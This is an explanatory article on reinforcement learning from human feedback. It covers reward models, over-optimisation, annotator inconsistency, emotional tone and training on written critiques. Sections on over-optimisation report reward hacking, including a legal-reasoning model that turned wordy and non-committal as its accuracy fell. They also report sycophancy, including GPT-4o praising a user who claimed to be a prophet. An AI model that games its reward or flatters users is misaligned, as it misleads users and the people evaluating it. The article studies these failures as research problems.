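# Human feedback that captures emotional tone, culture and context in the training of language models

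## How preference training works and what a comparison leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers collect the judgements, fit a scoring model that predicts them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and for the first ChatGPT later that year, and most chat assistants since then have been trained with some version of it. Usually, a person sees two answers to the same message and picks the better one. This records only which answer the person preferred, and researchers are increasingly studying what else developers should collect.

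### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts from a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Such a model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows a pretrained Llama model from Meta completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with unrelated web text.

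The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations with good answers. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples. The weakness of this step is that somebody has to write the ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that qualities such as tone and politeness rarely have one correct answer to copy, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one.

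Developers therefore use comparisons, in which the model generates two answers to a prompt and an annotator, usually a paid worker, picks one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a Meta-led study of preferences in five countries, shows how much this choice can matter with the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), while others want a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time").

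### The reward model

No team can ask a person about every answer the model produces during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the annotators. It is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer and r(x,y) for the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

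P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))

Here y′ is the other answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. When an annotator has chosen y over y′, the reward model's error on that comparison is the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))

Training adjusts the reward model until the average loss over all the comparisons is as small as possible.

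Suppose the reward model gives the secular reply 1.2 and the religious reply 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of annotators will choose the secular reply. If the next annotator chooses it, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chooses the religious reply, the loss is 1.17 and training narrows the gap, with a push a little more than twice as strong. The two pushes balance when 69% of annotators choose the secular reply, so training adjusts the scores until the predicted share matches the observed one.

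The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction as any other pair 0.8 apart, so comparisons cannot show whether both replies were good or both were bad. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer in the data is only better than the alternative shown, and that sometimes every answer offered is wrong.

### Optimising the policy

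In the last step developers train the language model itself, which the field calls the policy. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀ for the starting model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

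maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the policy and the starting model behave identically and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

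The exact solution to this objective is a policy that makes π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, where they write β for what is 1/β here. Take the two replies to the grieving user, assume the starting model gives each half the time, and keep the gap of 0.8. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the secular reply 69% of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so 98% of the time, so the reply that a sizeable minority of annotators preferred almost disappears from the output, even though no one decided to remove it.

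Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the policy directly to the comparisons but makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

### When the score stops tracking quality

A reward model's scores are estimates, and training pushes a policy towards answers with high scores, including those scored too highly. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Because human labels were too expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human labellers and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept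 rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They also found a simple formula for the gold score under best-of-n, a method that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows d(a − bd), where a and b are constants fitted to the data, so it peaks at d = a/(2b). They fitted the formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they increased n to 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty did no better than stopping earlier, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

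How far a developer can safely optimise depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes log M, further optimisation adds risk but no gain. Extra data also adds little, because the improvement depends on the logarithm of M. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion of them. This is a reason to collect more information from each judgement, but the experiment used only plain comparisons and a single true reward, so it does not show whether richer feedback would do better.

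The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks all the answers correctly, and optimising against it does no harm, however strong the optimisation. The harm depends on whether the reward's errors favour answers that training can find. A toy case in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has two common answers, with true acceptability 0.9 and 0.6. A third answer appears 2% of the time and has acceptability 0.4, but it has a feature that the reward overrates. The reward looks sound on ordinary samples because it ranks the two common answers correctly, but strong optimisation shifts the policy towards the rare bad one.

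Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning became wordier and persistently non-committal and used more citations and jargon, while its accuracy on 84 held-out items fell. The emotional counterpart is sycophancy, in which a model tends to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Lambert recalls that after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". Preference data can reinforce such replies if annotators give too much weight to supportiveness. With the grieving user, the risk is that the model offers too many condolences because they have scored well.

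### What one click omits

An annotator may choose the secular reply because the other one presumed a faith that the user never mentioned, or because it was longer or had a clumsy phrase in it. These reasons should lead to different behaviour on the next prompt, but the training record is identical in every case, so the reward model has to infer the reason from patterns across many choices. Zhang and colleagues invited annotators to explain their choices, and 44% of the annotations in their dataset include a written reason.

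The click also omits how much the choice mattered to the annotator. Suppose seven of ten annotators find the secular reply slightly better, while the other three find it cold enough to hurt. The data record only the seven-to-three split, and the fitted gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores is log(7/3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if the seven felt strongly and the three hardly cared, because in a case like this its size reflects how often annotators agree rather than how strongly they feel.

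The formula also has no term for the person who gave the verdict, since r(x,y) only scores an answer to a prompt. Halpern and colleagues say that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable for a factual question such as the capital of France. But when people disagree about what makes a good religious consolation, fitting one score to all their choices combines their preferences under an unstated voting rule.

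A comparison also leaves out the situation the annotator had in mind. "A loss" could be a parent's death, a miscarriage, a job or a football match. The user does not mention their religion in the message, so the annotator has to imagine a person, and may well imagine someone like themselves. Two annotators with the same values can disagree because they imagined different people. A split of 69 to 31 could come from any mixture of these causes, and we cannot separate them from the clicks alone.

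### Three things called emotional feedback

In proposals to add emotion to this record, "emotional feedback" can mean the tone of the answer, the feeling it causes in the user, or the feeling of the person who judges it.

Tone is a property of the text. Lambert illustrates it with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One tells the user to practise and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run. Developers track tone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked Claude Sonnet 5 for "wet blanket" responses, its term for excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. Sonnet 5 gave slightly more of these than Sonnet 4.6 but was markedly less sycophantic. It is useful to track both measures together because a loss of kindness can make a model less flattering.

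A reply's emotional tone is distinct from its effect on the user. A reply that every reader would call warm can still leave a mourner feeling handled, and a plain one can come as a relief. Measuring this effect requires evidence from the user. The annotator's own emotional state is distinct from both. Someone recently bereaved may judge the two replies differently than they would have a year earlier, and someone on their two-hundredth comparison of the day may feel very little. A score for "emotion" could measure the reply's tone, its effect on the user or the annotator's state, and a high value on one is weak evidence about the others.

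### Formats already in use

Developers have several ways to record more than a binary choice.

| Format | What the annotator does | What it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Marks one answer as good or bad | A verdict without a second answer | No degrees |
| Ranking | Orders several answers | Many comparisons at once: nine answers give 36 pairs | Tiring as the list grows |
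| Rating | Scores an answer, often from 1 to 5 | A rough level of quality | People use scales differently |
| Graded comparison | Says how much better one answer is | Some strength of preference | Developers often discard the grade |
| Ratings by aspect | Scores helpfulness, accuracy and so on separately | Part of the reason | Someone must choose the aspects in advance |
| Comment or edit | Explains or fixes the answer | The reason in the annotator's own words | Hard to turn into a training signal |

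Early work at Anthropic collected graded comparisons on an eight-point scale, but the reward model received only the direction of each choice. For Llama 2, Meta tried to keep the grade by using it to set a margin m, which changed the loss to −log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′) − m). With the gap of 0.8 from above and a margin of 3, the loss on a correctly predicted choice rises from 0.37 to about 2.3, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

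*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, offers some support for relying on binary choices. It analysed HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset with several kinds of feedback on the same answers, and found that binary choices already held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference. Scores and comments added only a modest amount. But a binary choice is itself a record of overall preference, so the test was bound to favour binary choices. The analysis also found that comments helped explain the size of a score and why annotators disagreed.

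### Where human judgements stand in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. For mathematics and code, developers rely heavily on rewards from programs that check the model's output, such as whether an answer is correct. In the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, most of the reinforcement learning used rewards of this kind, and preference-based reward models were added at the end to refine general behaviour.

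AI feedback has taken over much of the rest. A language model compares the answers in place of a person, sometimes guided by written principles. Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was aimed at the values in such a document, Claude's constitution. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little bias, while AI data are consistent but biased, so the AI's errors tend to push the model in the same direction.

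A reply to a grieving user can't be checked against an answer key. For such tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant kinds of supervision, preferences and rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a language model usually uses to score the answer. Some studies report better results from rubrics than from preference-trained reward models, but there has been little data in which the same experts supply both preferences and rubrics. Rubrics also make training depend heavily on the quality of the model that applies them, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. The leading companies have not made public how much of their preference data comes from people and how much from machines. Lambert thinks projects should start with AI feedback, and that larger ones will probably end up adding human feedback.

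## When a recorded choice reflects a preference

Recording more about each choice helps only if the annotator had a preference to record. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have none. They say RLHF depends on three assumptions: people have preferences about the answers they see, the annotation task captures those preferences, and pooling many judgements recovers the signal when annotators disagree. Other researchers already dispute the third, because people hold different values. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. If they are right, a better rule for combining judgements cannot repair the data, because some judgements carry no information about anyone's values.

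They accept that the assumptions hold reasonably well when one answer is clearly better. They doubt that the assumptions hold for judgements of qualities such as harmfulness, political neutrality and emotional support, where the criteria are vague and the annotator may never have considered the question.

### Four kinds of response

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but must respond. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to questions on several political issues correlated only weakly with their later answers to the same questions. This suggested that many of them had no stable attitude to measure. Later survey research found that adding a "don't know" option changes the results substantially.

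A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often form preferences this way rather than carrying a complete ranking in their heads. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one option over another but then set a higher price on the one they had rejected. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording alone can change choices. People respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two are the same fact. A constructed preference still carries some information, since it reflects considerations that matter to the person, but it may not hold in another context.

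A recorded choice is a measurement artefact when it comes from a fault in the task or in how the annotator carried it out, for example by misreading the answer or misunderstanding the scale. A genuine preference lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what they do, though it can still be unsettled.

The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers, sometimes the same answer more than once.

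| Kind of response | One annotator's scores for the same answer | Proposed test | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | Ask again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | Reword the question without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
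| Measurement artefact | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message | Swap the order of the answers; check how people understand the criteria | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement about insurrection (real but unsettled) | Should pass all the tests | Train on it and allow for different values |

### What asking again can show

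The simplest of these tests is to repeat a question and count how often the annotator gives the same answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people want chatbots to use remembered information about them, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), and more often when their original preference had been strong. Some of the other 24 may have been ties, since participants could also rate the two answers as about the same.

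A 68% rate of repeated choices is hard to interpret because different patterns of preference can produce it. If there are no ties and annotators favour one answer in every pair, choosing it 80% of the time independently in each round, they will make the same choice twice on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. If they instead have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, the rate is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is also 68%. In the first case every choice carries some information about preference, but in the second nearly two thirds of the choices carry none. A third round would not distinguish the two cases, because both would give three identical choices on 52% of pairs. The expected rates first differ in the fourth round, with four identical choices on 41% of pairs in the first case and 44% in the second.

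Repetition shows how unstable the choices are, but it is a poor way to tell a non-attitude from a weak or constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by looking at the content being rated. They call widely varying scores for a greeting a non-attitude because they cannot think what anyone would prefer about it. They call the scores for an answer about Kanye West a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

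### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for cases where one annotator had scored answers to near-identical prompts, and counted scores that differed by 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of the 683 pairs (20%). But in about half of these, the two answers were not identical, so the annotator may have had good reason to score them differently.

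In 44 of the pairs, the prompt, answer and model were the same. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers do not show how common each kind is in RLHF data, because the researchers selected only cases with large gaps. The researchers sorted the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This result follows largely from how they sorted the cases, although they take it as support for their categories.

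The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States each rated the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. No one rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Two of these pairs show that inconsistency matters for training when averaging across annotators doesn't remove it. In one pair, the prompts were two wordings of a question about how to reverse-engineer an app. About 22% of annotators changed their ratings by more than 30 points between the versions, but the average ratings were 48 and 49 because the increases and decreases cancelled out. In the other pair, the question was how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. About 24% of annotators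 changed their ratings by more than 30 points, and the averages were 80 and 65, so a reward model trained on the pooled ratings would learn to respond to the wording. This is good evidence that wording effects can survive averaging, though it rests on one pair, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

The paper's headline result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

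inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of their ratings drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1.

The ratio does not measure whether someone would give the same rating again. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to harmful. An annotator who rates a harmless question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 90 has high variance within that theme, while one who rates every mention of self-harm 90 has none. The second annotator looks more consistent but distinguishes less between harmless and dangerous prompts. This might also help explain why the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts as more harmful overall.

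The two headline numbers are also smaller than they look. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, the majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from.

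In PluriHarms, age, race, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits all had small effects on the inconsistency ratio. Gender came closest to the usual 5% level of statistical significance, but no trait reached it. The theme accounted for far more of the variation than the annotator did. Developers therefore cannot avoid inconsistency by recruiting from particular groups.

### When annotators understand "helpful" differently

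An annotator can answer consistently when a question is repeated and still interpret it differently from other annotators. Survey researchers want questions to have measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same underlying attitude have the same chance of giving each response, whatever group they belong to. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

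A user who is struggling with a loss might be given three possible replies. One explains how grief tends to unfold, another offers sympathy, and the third gives the details of a local bereavement group. Three annotators might agree completely about which reply is the most informative, the most comforting and the most practical. But if the task asks only which is most helpful, they may each interpret "helpful" differently and consistently choose a different reply. A developer would see three people with different values and might train a separate reward for each, when it would be better to ask a clearer question.

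Asking about each quality separately would show whether the word "helpful" caused the disagreement. It would not settle which quality a mourner needs most, and annotators may well disagree about that because of their values. Researchers can look for the problem in existing data with differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether people from different groups who answer related questions alike still differ on this one. They can also ask annotators how they interpreted the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues did not run such a test on either dataset, so it is unknown how often annotators disagree because they interpret "helpful" differently.

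### Fatigue, mood and stress

The same annotator may also judge differently when tired or upset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators under sustained strain may come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. Averaging would remove such shifts if they went in random directions, but not if many annotators worked under similar conditions and shifted the same way.

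Suppose a fraction f of the judgements come from annotators under strain, and the strain raises their chance of choosing the validating reply by δ. Across all judgements, that chance then rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the validating reply in an evenly matched pair is chosen 53% of the time instead of 50%, and the gap between the fitted Bradley-Terry scores grows from zero to 0.12. Training can magnify this shift. If the starting model gives each reply half the time and β is 0.2, the trained policy gives the validating reply 65% of the time.

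Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the idea on data, and their values for f and δ are illustrative. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. The proposed audit would run 200 prompts through three versions of an open model, saved at successive stages of training, and measure how early and how strongly each version validates the user. It could show that this style becomes more common after preference training, but not that annotators' stress is the reason. A direct test would need companies' private records of what each annotator saw and chose over time.

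Evidence from other kinds of annotation is thin. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and fatigue, but its designers simulated both because they found no figures for how fatigue affects particular tasks. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) uses real logs from three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over seven batches, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and two of the students gave the same label in longer and longer runs. Both changes look like fatigue, but the logs contain no direct measure of tiredness, and the best predictor of disagreement was how far apart in time the students had labelled a tweet.

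### Stable differences between annotators

An annotator's past ratings noticeably help to predict the next one, and they would be little help if recorded judgements were mostly random. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 an annotator's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict the same person's ratings of the other 50. It was off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with 25 when it received the average ratings of all the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found these same ratings inconsistent. The improvement shows that annotators differ in ways that carry over from prompt to prompt, although some of it may come from a habit of using high or low numbers.

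In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. A classifier identified the right annotator 57% of the time from a single label and explanation, compared with 25% by chance. When 50 of an annotator's labels and explanations were averaged, its accuracy rose to 96%. This suggests that developers need many judgements from the same person to learn what is particular to that person. However, the classifier may have recognised writing habits as well as judgements, and a recognisable writing style doesn't necessarily reflect an opinion.

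Researchers call such differences human label variation, a term Barbara Plank introduced in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) for plausible differences between annotators, including cases where several answers are correct. The concept is based on the assumption that people usually give their best judgement, and Ghafouri and colleagues doubt something close to this. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) offers some support for the assumption. Annotators could select several labels for each item but chose just one in 83% of responses, which means that much of the variation came from differences between people who each gave a clear answer. However, Converse's surveys showed that clear answers are not always stable.

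Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve disagreement between annotators as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it represents the plurality of human values. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, and less than a quarter of that disagreement was pure error. They want developers to publish each annotator's judgements, much as courts publish dissenting opinions alongside a binding ruling. They admit that it is hard in practice to tell real variation from error.

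The same data can contain both inconsistent choices by individual annotators and lasting differences between them. Suppose one annotator chooses the secular reply to the grieving user 80% of the time, and another chooses the religious reply 80% of the time. When shown the same pair again, each would contradict their own earlier choice 32% of the time, and they would disagree with each other 68% of the time. Discarding both annotators' choices as unreliable would lose a real difference between them, but attributing every disagreement to their values would treat some random variation as preference.

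The evidence on prediction makes it unlikely that most recorded judgements reflect no preference, but the PRISM and reactor examples show that some are unstable or depend on wording. To measure how common each kind is in a preference dataset, developers need several annotators per item and some items that the same person judges twice. The most widely used datasets lack such repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They say it is still an open question whether a reward model would improve if developers used the results to filter or weight its training data.

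## Written feedback as a training signal

Repeating a question can show whether an annotator's choice is stable, but not why they made it. The most direct way to find out is to ask for a written explanation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cheerful message to a friend who has lost a job. A human critic faults the message for "toxic positivity" and for dismissing the friend's feelings. A developer can learn from this critique what to avoid in similar messages, which they couldn't learn from a click.

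A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written feedback between this single bit and a full demonstration, because a critic can locate an error or suggest a fix without writing the whole answer. Text is difficult to use directly in reinforcement learning, which maximises a number. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress the text, from training on the whole critique to reducing it to one score.

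Developers have three main ways to use a critique. They can have the model revise its answer and then train it on the revision. They can put critiques into the prompt of a grader, a language model that reads answers and scores them. Or they can train the grader to reproduce the expert's critique and score.

### Marking faults in parts of an answer

An earlier method got more detail from annotators without using free text. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark irrelevant or repetitive parts of an answer and false or unverifiable statements, and note any missing information. They trained a separate reward model to predict each type of fault. The relevance model gave +1 or −1 for each clause, the factual model did the same for each sentence, and the completeness model scored the whole answer. They weighted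 the three rewards 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The penalty for a false sentence therefore came at the end of that sentence, which made it easier for the policy to learn what had gone wrong.

Annotators rated the resulting answers better overall than those from ordinary preference training in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with the rest tied. The advantage is small, but the ordinary method had trained directly on overall preferences. The weights also mattered a great deal. Without the relevance model, answers became about 76% longer because the policy copied large amounts of text from its sources. The main limitation is that someone has to choose the types of fault in advance, so an annotator who found an answer cold or presumptuous would have had no label for it.

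### Training on revised answers

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used written feedback to improve summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary, and a version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions of it. The same model picked the revision that best followed the critique, and the researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce such summaries directly. The fine-tuning needs no reward because the model imitates the chosen text.

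The method's weak point was choosing among revisions. In a human evaluation, the model's choice beat a randomly chosen revision 56% of the time, while the longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time. The best system used both critiques and comparisons, so comparisons still added something to the critiques. It generated 64 summaries with the critique-trained model and kept the one that scored highest on a reward model trained on comparisons. Evaluators found its summaries about as good as human-written ones, preferring them 50.8% of the time.

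Song and colleagues brought revision into reinforcement learning. A model answers, receives a critique and tries again. When they simply rewarded both attempts, the second improved but the first hardly did. This is a problem because users want a good answer the first time. Their solution was to train the model to give the revised answer y₁ in response to the original prompt x, with no critique in view. Training raises or lowers the probability of y₁ in proportion to

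A = R(x,y₁) − average reward of the first attempts

where R is the reward. Suppose 20% of first attempts solve a puzzle and all the revisions do. The usual method compares the revisions with one another, so A = 1 − 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing. Comparing them with the first attempts gives A = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

On a set of logic puzzles, first-attempt accuracy was 37% with rewards alone, 80% with this method, and 88% with a variant in which the model learned to predict critiques of its own answers. On a story-writing benchmark scored from 1 to 10, rewards alone gave 6.8, while the two methods gave 8.8 and 8.4. The gains in mathematics were only a few points.

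Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with a sentence stating whether the answer was correct. This worked less well on puzzles and mathematics, so the gains did not come only from a second try. However, a model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques for a learner with 8 billion, and the critiques may have given away part of the solution. The method still needs R, and although a program can check a puzzle, R for the stories was another model's judgement.

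### Updating a grader with fresh critiques

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, address this problem directly. They consider tasks that an expert can judge well but where the expert has time for only a small fraction of the model's output. A cheaper grader scores everything else, and the expert's critiques keep the grader accurate. They tested this in two settings:

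- Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote plans for the best first experiment on an AI alignment research proposal. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert.

In both settings the grader started as a copy of the model in training. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer it saw and gave a score from 0 to 100.

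Training against a fixed grader led to over-optimisation within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton therefore worked in a loop:

1. Collect the expert's critiques of the model's current answers.
2. Update the grader with them.
3. Train the model against the grader for 50 steps.
4. Have the expert score about 100 new answers. If the scores have not dropped significantly, continue training. If they have, stop and return to the first step.

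They used this version when they put the critiques in the grader's prompt. Fine-tuned graders stayed reliable for longer, so they skipped the check for those and updated them every 250 to 800 steps.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(expert score after the method − expert score before training) / (expert score after direct training − expert score before training)

In direct training, the expert scores every answer. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering 35% of the gap adds about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans. Ye and Benton stopped direct training when the model's outputs started to get too similar. A result of 100% means that a method matched the score at that point, which may not be the best possible score.

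| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's instructions but no critiques | 8% of the gap | 39% of the gap |
| Critiques used to write its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques and scores | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

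The best prompts for the grader were mostly rubrics that a strong model wrote from ten of the expert's critiques at a time. Most of the expert samples were used to choose among candidate prompts and check for over-optimisation. For Haiku, the best prompts did no better than the expert's original instructions. For Qwen they helped, but almost all the improvement came before the first update.

Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more data. With too few examples, it reduced the Qwen grader's agreement with the expert. The smallest successful run started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. Fresh critiques also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted Qwen's training from scratch, the updated graders recovered the whole gap, but the first grader, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not.

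The reductions are large, but a human expert would still have many critiques to write. The Qwen prompting run used 3,000 samples, about 50 times fewer than direct training, which implies that direct training used roughly 150,000. A threefold reduction still leaves about 50,000. At ten minutes per critique, those would take a person more than 8,000 hours. The run that recovered 80% with 20 times fewer samples would take about 1,250 hours.

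### Why graders trained on scores did worse

Ye and Benton also trained a Qwen grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as their largest fine-tuning run. Over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but this disappeared again as the model's stories changed.

A likely explanation is that a grader trained on scores alone can rely on features that merely accompany good writing in the current stories, which leaves it open to reward hacking. A grader that has learned the expert's reasons must identify a fault before lowering the score, which may still work when the stories change. However, some of the difference may come from the grader trained on full critiques writing out its reasoning before scoring, while the other produced a number immediately.

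Another result is better evidence that the text itself is useful. Ye and Benton showed the grader the expert's critique without the score and had it write its own assessment and score. They then trained it to do the same without the critique. This closed about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the same amount of data with scores included, so experts may not need to give scores.

### What a simulated expert leaves untested

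In these experiments, a stronger language model wrote all the critiques and judged the results in place of human experts. Its scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points, but it always worked from the same written instructions, which included a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musing. Human experts get tired, write less and disagree with one another, and their critiques may leave out what influenced them. The experiments do not show whether the method would work under those conditions, or whether human readers would prefer the stories. Ye and Benton acknowledge that the simulation is a simplification, and they ran each method only once or twice.

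Wang, Wang and colleagues compared human critiques with those of model graders, which critique two answers before picking the better one. A grader can pick the right answer for a bad reason, since a guess is right half the time. When the grader agreed with the human choice, its critique did not match the human one in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

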